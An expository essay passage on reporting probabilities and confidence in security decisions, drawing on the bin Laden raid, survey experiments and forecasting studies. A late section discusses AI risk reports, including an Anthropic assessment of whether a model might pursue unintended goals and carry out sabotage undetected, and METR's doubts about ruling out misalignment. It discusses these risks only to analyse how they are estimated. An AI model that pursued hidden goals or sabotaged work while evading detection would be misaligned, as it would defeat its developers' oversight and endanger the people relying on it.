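The case is weaker support for responsiveness. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that Bush held back partly because waiting would do little harm, since analysts thought the reactor was years away from producing weapons-grade material and they could keep studying it. But the officials at the 2008 briefing put the reactor "weeks and possibly months" from starting up. In The Algemeiner's *Former White House Adviser* (2016), the adviser explains that once the reactor was running, an attack could spread radioactive material and poison thousands of civilians. The time for a safe strike was therefore running out, even though Syria may have been years from a bomb. The alternative an official described at the briefing was diplomacy backed by the threat of force, not gathering more intelligence.

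Abbottabad is a better example. In autumn 2010 Obama asked for other ways to identify the compound's residents. By spring 2011 the agencies had tried the feasible ones without success, and every week of waiting increased the risk that bin Laden would leave. Friedman and Zeckhauser call responsiveness the only major element of uncertainty that changed in those months. But if Graham Allison was right that Morell's whole team put the probability that bin Laden was there at 60 percent in December, that had risen too, since most advisers said about 80 percent in March.

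### Why Morell said 60 percent

Friedman and Zeckhauser also draw on Morell's 2015 memoir to recount more of his exchange with Obama. Obama asked why the leader of the CIA's bin Laden team said 95 percent when Morell said 60. Morell explained that the counterterrorism officials trusted their ability to find people because they had been doing it successfully. His own experience with Iraq had left him wary of basing a strategic decision on circumstantial evidence. He thought the biggest mistake of the analysts working on Iraq was that they "did not rigorously ask themselves how confident they were".

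The two men disagreed about how far to trust a circumstantial case, and Morell recalls that this discussion did much to frame Obama's choice. An average estimate of 69 percent would have hidden their disagreement. Friedman and Zeckhauser cite the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May, who recommended asking advisers for numbers because they knew no better way of "exposing hidden differences".

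In a 2014 interview with NPR, Friedman described Morell's reasoning a little differently, saying Morell told Obama that he was "lowballing" his estimate a bit because he remembered Iraq. If Morell believed 70 percent and said 60 to be careful, he was mixing caution into the likelihood, which Friedman and Zeckhauser tell analysts not to do. If Iraq had taught him that circumstantial cases are usually weaker than they look, 60 was his honest estimate. Obama could find out which was true by asking, but he would not have known to ask if he had heard only a combined figure.

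In their 2014 article, Friedman and Zeckhauser wanted analysts to give the president a probability and a judgment of responsiveness, "but only one of each". In 2018 they qualify this by treating the range of opinion as useful in its own right. A president still needs a single probability to compare a raid with no raid, but he also needs to know who disagrees and why, in case the advisers are relying on different evidence.

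### The experiment at the National War College

Such fine distinctions are useful only if decision makers notice them. In August 2016, Friedman and Zeckhauser surveyed 223 national security professionals taking a mid-career course at the National War College in Washington, 88 percent of those invited. About a third of the respondents came from civilian agencies, and 12 percent were officers from other countries.

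Each respondent read about three decisions: a raid to free hostages, a drone strike on a suspected terrorist, and restrictions on air travel after a warning of an attack. Friedman and Zeckhauser randomly varied four things in each story. The first was the probability, which took one of two values 15 percentage points apart, such as a 60 or 75 percent chance that the hostages were in the building. The others were whether the analysts had little or a lot of reliable evidence, whether their disagreement was minimal or significant, and whether they believed further investigation could substantially change their assessment. Respondents then rated four statements on a seven-point scale, including "Decision makers should gather more information before making a choice".

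The article's supporting information gives the size of each effect. Respondents were more willing to delay by

- 0.59 points when the assessment could change substantially
- 0.53 points when the probability was the less favourable one
- 0.46 points when the analysts disagreed significantly
- 0.28 points when they had little reliable evidence.

Responsiveness affected willingness to delay at least twice as much as it affected any other rating, as Friedman and Zeckhauser had predicted. It made almost no difference to whether people found acting ethically problematic. Having little reliable evidence had its largest effect, 0.46 points, on whether people thought the action would be hard to defend to the public. The difference of 15 percentage points in probability had the largest effect on support for the action itself, at 0.82 points.

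Disagreement did not behave as predicted. Friedman and Zeckhauser expected it to matter most for ethics and politics, but its largest effect was on willingness to delay. The mean ratings for gathering more information show how it combined with responsiveness:

| | Assessment could change | Assessment unlikely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Significant disagreement | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Minimal disagreement | 5.19 | 4.31 |

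Disagreement among the analysts made no clear difference when the assessment could change, but it raised the mean by 0.70 points when the assessment was unlikely to change. Friedman and Zeckhauser interpret this as a sensible two-step rule in which people first ask whether there is more to learn and, if there isn't, still hesitate while the analysts disagree.

That is generous by the standard of their own 2014 article, where waiting has no value if nothing new will arrive. Perhaps the respondents didn't believe the analysts. If experts disagree significantly, it is natural to suspect that more work could settle something, whatever the analysts say. Even with minimal disagreement and little prospect of change, the mean was 4.31, slightly above the middle of the scale, so people leaned towards gathering more information when the story gave them little reason to. The stories also only described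 an assessment that "could substantially change", with no period or probabilities, so the experiment did not test reports as detailed as the three at 70 percent.

Friedman and Zeckhauser acknowledge that a survey cannot reproduce the pressures of a real decision and that it is hard to know how strong to make the wording. They warn against treating the effects as estimates of what would happen in government or of how valuable the information would be in a given case. They also knew of no real case in which officials had discussed all three kinds of confidence together.

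### The online forecasters

The other experiment tested whether people making estimates can tell the three kinds of confidence apart. In June 2016, Friedman and Zeckhauser recruited 1,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The participants were not experts and spent, on average, less than an hour a day on political news. Each answered 10 questions from a list of 20, such as whether Hillary Clinton would win the presidential election. For each answer, they gave a probability and rated, on five-point scales, how reliable their evidence was, how much reasonable people could differ, and how much their answer could change with further study.

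Only 17 percent of the time did someone give all three ratings the same value. Reliability had a correlation of 0.27 with range of opinion and 0.34 with responsiveness, while range of opinion and responsiveness had a correlation of 0.53. (A correlation of 1 would mean that two ratings always rose and fell together in a straight line, and 0 that they had no such relationship.)

Careless clicking would also produce low correlations, so Friedman and Zeckhauser checked whether people separated the ratings in consistent ways from question to question, and found that they did. For example, with their probability estimates and other ratings held constant, respondents tended to report unusually reliable evidence on Clinton's chances and little prospect of changing their minds, but also unusually wide room for disagreement. Across the questions, 65 percent of such differences were statistically significant.

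So untrained people can tell the three apart, and Friedman and Zeckhauser infer that professionals should do so even better, but that doesn't mean the ratings are good. The supporting information shows that respondents gave Britain, on average, a 60 percent chance of formally leaving the European Union by the end of 2016, although the question mentioned that there was no timetable. Britain didn't leave until January 2020, yet respondents rated the reliability of their evidence at 3.82 out of 5, well above the average of 3.40 for all questions. The survey also didn't question the same people again to see whether the answers they had called changeable changed more, as a test of responsiveness would require.

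### The briefing Friedman wanted for Obama

Friedman had already moved beyond one number and one judgment of responsiveness by July 2014, a few months after the first article appeared online. Asked by NPR what Obama should have heard, he suggested a briefing along these lines:

- The chance that bin Laden is in Abbottabad is 65 percent.
- People disagree about this, and their own estimates run from 40 to 95 percent.
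- The United States has watched the compound for about nine months and reviewed the intelligence some 40 times, so this is probably the best estimate it will get.

He called these likelihood, confidence and responsiveness. The 65 percent was only an example of "some kind of weighted average", but it is odd that it falls below the equal-weighted average of 69 percent, since Friedman had just described the lowest estimates as the least credible. Halving the weight on only the 95 percent estimate would produce 65 percent.

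The interviewer, Robert Siegel, replied that a president would then ask who had given the low figure. Friedman agreed that a president should ask, but said that Obama and his advisers had already gone around the table explaining their disagreements and were still stuck on what to do next.

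## Verbal forecasts and the case of AI risk

The briefing that Friedman wanted for Obama opened with a percentage. An ordinary American intelligence report would have used a term from a seven-step scale, from "remote" to "almost certainly". Friedman and Zeckhauser object that such terms make an estimate vaguer without changing what it implies. If "even chance" covers a range centred on 50 percent, a reader with no other information should treat it as 50 percent, and the same reasoning applies to the other six terms. The scale therefore limits analysts to seven numbers, a rule that Friedman and Zeckhauser doubt the agencies would accept if someone proposed it openly.

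### Remote chances

The scale works worst for unlikely disasters. If "remote" means anything from 0 to 10 percent, and no part of that range is more plausible than another, it averages out to 5 percent. That is probably far higher than the chance that terrorists will soon capture a Pakistani nuclear weapon, or that North Korea will soon launch a nuclear attack. As Friedman and Zeckhauser point out, a "remote" chance could be one in ten, one in a hundred or one in a million.

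Those differences can determine what a government should do. Suppose that spending $1 million would prevent a disaster costing $1 billion. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of the disaster is above one in a thousand. The government should therefore pay if the chance is one in a hundred, which makes the expected loss $10 million, but not if it is one in a million, which makes the expected loss only $1,000.

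Averaging doesn't help a reader who can't tell which of the three the analyst meant. With equal weights, the expected probability is

(0.1 + 0.01 + 0.000001) ÷ 3 = 0.037, or 3.7 percent.

Nearly all of the reader's figure comes from the one-in-ten possibility. If the analyst meant one in a million, that figure is more than 36,000 times too high.

Friedman and Zeckhauser's midpoint rule applies only to readers with no other information. One could object that readers know something about the world, and that nobody who hears "remote" in connection with a North Korean attack will seriously consider 9 percent. But those readers would still have to work out whether the risk is one in a hundred or one in a million, which is the analyst's job.

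### The cost of rounding

Words can also mislead about ordinary probabilities. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, cite the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. The Joint Chiefs of Staff privately thought a force of Cuban exiles had about a 30 percent chance of overthrowing Fidel Castro. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this to mean the odds were good.

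The 2018 study measures a different loss, which occurs even when the reader knows what range a word covers. It uses 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 for the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. The volunteers gave percentages on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. Friedman and colleagues divided the probability scale into bands and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its band. They compared the forecasts' Brier scores, which measure average squared error, before and after this replacement.

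The median increases in error were:

| Scale | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven words, with official 2015 ranges | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Three bands (low, medium and high confidence) | 7.3% | 54.7% |
| Two bands (phrases such as "we judge") | 22.1% | 141.7% |

The superforecasters were the most accurate 2 percent of participants each year. Their losses look so large partly because their errors were already so small. A forecaster who gives a 2 percent chance to an event that doesn't happen has a squared error of 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 25 percent, the midpoint of the lower of two bands, raises the error to 0.0625, about 156 times as large.

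With seven words and the official ranges, the typical loss was only about 1 percent. Friedman and colleagues emphasise that the loss was consistent across groups of forecasters, but an agency might reasonably accept such a small loss if numbers caused other problems. The better reasons for using numbers are that many readers, like Kennedy, don't know what range the writer had in mind, and that words cannot distinguish between very small probabilities.

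The study gives only mixed support for the second reason. Rounding all forecasts between 0 and 14 percent to the middle of that band raised the superforecasters' median error by 32 percent. For forecasters as a whole, it raised the mean error by 3.4 percent but slightly lowered the median. So the best forecasters could distinguish between small probabilities, but it is less clear that ordinary forecasters could. The Brier score is also nearly useless for comparing a forecast of one in a hundred with one of one in a million. If the event doesn't happen, their squared errors are 0.0001 and practically zero.

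The forecasts were also short-term, made on average 76 days before their questions closed. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't show how much precision is worth when events are years away.

### How officials handle numbers

Another common worry is that officials will mistake a number for a scientific measurement and act rashly. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this in experiments published in 2017 as *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*. They gave people stories about decisions such as a hostage rescue, with probabilities in words for some readers and in percentages for others. For example, some read that the hostages were "likely" to be in a compound in Syria, and others that the chance was 65 percent.

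Giving probabilities as numbers instead of words made readers more cautious. Among 199 students at a military college who read only the hostage story, average support for the raid was 5.33 out of 7 with words and 4.52 with numbers. Their willingness to wait for more information rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Support also fell among 1,458 members of the public, by 0.45 points across three stories. But in a second group of 208 officials it fell by only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance.

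Friedman and colleagues leave open why numbers had this effect. The verbal version may have made the raid sound safer. It described harm to civilians as "unlikely", while the numerical version gave a 35 percent chance, and many people would probably take "unlikely" to mean less than that. If so, giving the number kept readers from underestimating the risk.

People were less accurate with numbers than with words when they had to make the estimates themselves. In a second experiment, the 208 officials and another 1,561 members of the public judged statements such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. One group answered in percentages and the other used the seven words. To compare them fairly, Friedman and colleagues converted every answer to the same seven values before scoring. Officials who gave percentages had errors 14 percent larger than those who used words, and among the public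 the gap was 11 percent. People using percentages also gave more extreme answers. Among the officials, these averaged 26 points away from 50 percent, compared with 19 points for those using words. The difference between words and numbers disappeared among people with above-median accuracy.

This is compatible with the tournament results. Rounding a good forecast discards information, but a coarse scale can reduce overconfidence in quick guesses. Agencies could still report numerical estimates if they trained people to make them.

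A much larger study shows how badly officials need that training. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Friedman analysed 63,130 judgments by 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, most of them military officers on advanced courses. Statements to which they gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true about 57 percent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering "50 percent" to every question.

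The officials answered short surveys rather than preparing intelligence reports, so the study measures their intuitions. Even so, it shows that asking people for a percentage does not improve their judgment.

Friedman concludes that the choice between words and numbers made no meaningful difference, because officials who used words were also overconfident. Statements they called "almost certain" were true only 68 percent of the time. But statements they called "remote" were true 12 percent of the time, while statements that other officials gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. The comparison is imperfect, because "remote" also covers statements that officials might have given a 1 percent chance, and the two groups did not answer the same mix of questions. Still, it suggests that people reserve "remote" for things they have good reason to doubt.

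The overconfidence was partly correctable. At the start of the survey, Friedman had a random group of officials read a warning, which took about two minutes, that earlier participants had been too sure of themselves. The warned officials' average score was 0.274, better than the others' 0.291. Friedman could give that warning only because he had scored thousands of earlier answers against the truth.

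### Anthropic's "very low" risk

AI developers now publish verbal estimates of unlikely disasters. Friedman and Zeckhauser's 2014 article does not discuss AI, but two of its questions apply to these estimates: what probability do the words imply, and how much might that probability change?

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, assess whether models made by the AI company Anthropic might act on goals their developers did not intend and so contribute to a catastrophe. In their summary, they call the risk "very low, but not fully negligible" without giving a number, so the phrase could mean one in a hundred or one in a million.

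The summary also describes several ways the harm could come about, with "similar but low levels of absolute risk". The chance that at least one of several things will happen can't be smaller than the chance of any one of them, so if each of these risks is "low", the overall risk can't be "very low". Bowman and colleagues were presumably using both terms loosely. If they had used numbers, they would have noticed the problem, and a reader could have added up the risks.

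They also say they are "moderately confident" that the model Claude Opus 4 has no consistent dangerous goals, and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. This is as ambiguous as the "high confidence" in the 2002 estimate on Iraq. Suppose it describes the probability and not the evidence, and that a disaster would require both the goals and the ability. If "moderately confident" means 80 percent, and the two are independent, the chance that the model has both is

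0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent.

If it means 95 percent, the chance is 0.25 percent, or one-sixteenth as much. Bowman and colleagues also consider safeguards and particular routes to harm. But a reader can't tell how much the safeguards need to reduce the risk without knowing which figure is closer.

Anthropic called the risk "very low" in February 2026 and "low" in August. The change in wording could mean at least three things:

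- The risk had grown because newer models were more capable.
- Anthropic had learned something that made it raise its estimate.
- Its estimate was much the same, but it had less trust in the evidence and chose a more cautious word.

Friedman and Zeckhauser would treat the first as a change in the world, like bin Laden leaving the compound. The second is what they call responsiveness, and the third concerns the quality of the evidence. The words "very low" and "low" do not distinguish among the three.

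METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, separated likelihood from confidence more clearly in its October 2026 review. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But it found Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In the terms Friedman and Zeckhauser added in 2018, METR agreed with Anthropic about the likelihood but doubted the reliability of the evidence. A developer deciding whether to delay a release would still want to know how much a few more months of testing could change the estimate.

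With very small probabilities, though, it is hard to keep likelihood and confidence apart. Suppose a company's safety argument implies a risk of one in 10,000, but there is a 10 percent chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is one in a hundred. By Friedman and Zeckhauser's own averaging rule, the overall risk is

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109,

or about one in 900. Doubts about a 60 percent estimate can push it either way, but an estimate of one in 10,000 has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. Someone who thinks the evidence is weak should therefore usually give a higher probability as well as reporting low confidence.

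### Defined words, ranges and resilience

One remedy is to keep the words and define them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre assigns numerical ranges to the probability words in its assessments of AI and cyber threats, as the 2015 American rules do for intelligence reports. Egg Syntax, who writes about AI safety, has proposed standard words for that field. If Anthropic's reports all used such a scale, readers could at least tell whether "low" meant a higher probability than "very low".

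The lowest range on the existing American scale is 1 to 5 percent, so the scale has no term for a risk of one in a thousand. A scale for catastrophes would need several steps below 1 percent, perhaps one for each factor of ten.

Gregory Lewis's proposal to give a precise number along with its resilience is closer to Friedman and Zeckhauser's. For example, a hypothetical developer might put the risk from a model at 1 percent, and expect six more months of testing to lower that to 0.5 percent with 90 percent probability or raise it to 5.5 percent with 10 percent probability. Weighted by probability, the two possible estimates average 1 percent, as they should. The statement gives a regulator a reason to insist on the tests, which "low risk, moderate confidence" does not.

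A numerical range can be ambiguous too. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35–65 percent chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If the two figures come from different authors, readers should know who holds which view and why. If the range is one hedged estimate, it amounts to 50 percent for anyone who has to act on it now. The width would be more useful if it showed how far the estimate might move by a given date.

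### Probabilities of extinction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no similar past events to count and no established theory to calculate from.

Friedman and Zeckhauser answer part of this. The CIA had no set of similar compounds to count either, and Obama still had to decide. A government that ignores an estimate because it is unreliable must also decide, and if it does nothing, it acts as though the risk were too small to justify a response. Reporting the weakness of the evidence separately also addresses the complaint that a bare number looks scientific.

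But their argument doesn't show that the number is accurate, and Friedman's survey shows how far officials' estimates can be from the truth. The usual remedy, scoring people's forecasts and correcting them, hardly works for rare disasters. If 100 independent disasters each have a 1 percent chance of happening, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them will happen. In that case, a forecaster who gave each a chance of one in a million would have an almost perfect score. Success on questions that close within a few months is also weak evidence of skill at predicting something unprecedented decades away.

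Averaging makes the difficulty worse. If one of ten advisers puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent and the other nine say one in a million, the average is about 1 percent, and nearly all of it comes from one person. The estimate therefore depends largely on how much weight that adviser gets, and halving the weight roughly halves the estimate. In the bin Laden case, by contrast, any reasonable weights gave about 70 percent.

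A government can sometimes avoid choosing between estimates. It can work out how high the risk would have to be for a measure to be worthwhile, such as one in a thousand in the earlier example, and then check whether any serious estimate is lower. A cheap precaution may be worthwhile at every estimate that informed people defend. A very expensive one, such as halting AI development, may be worthwhile at 10 percent but not at one in a million, and then Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies in full.
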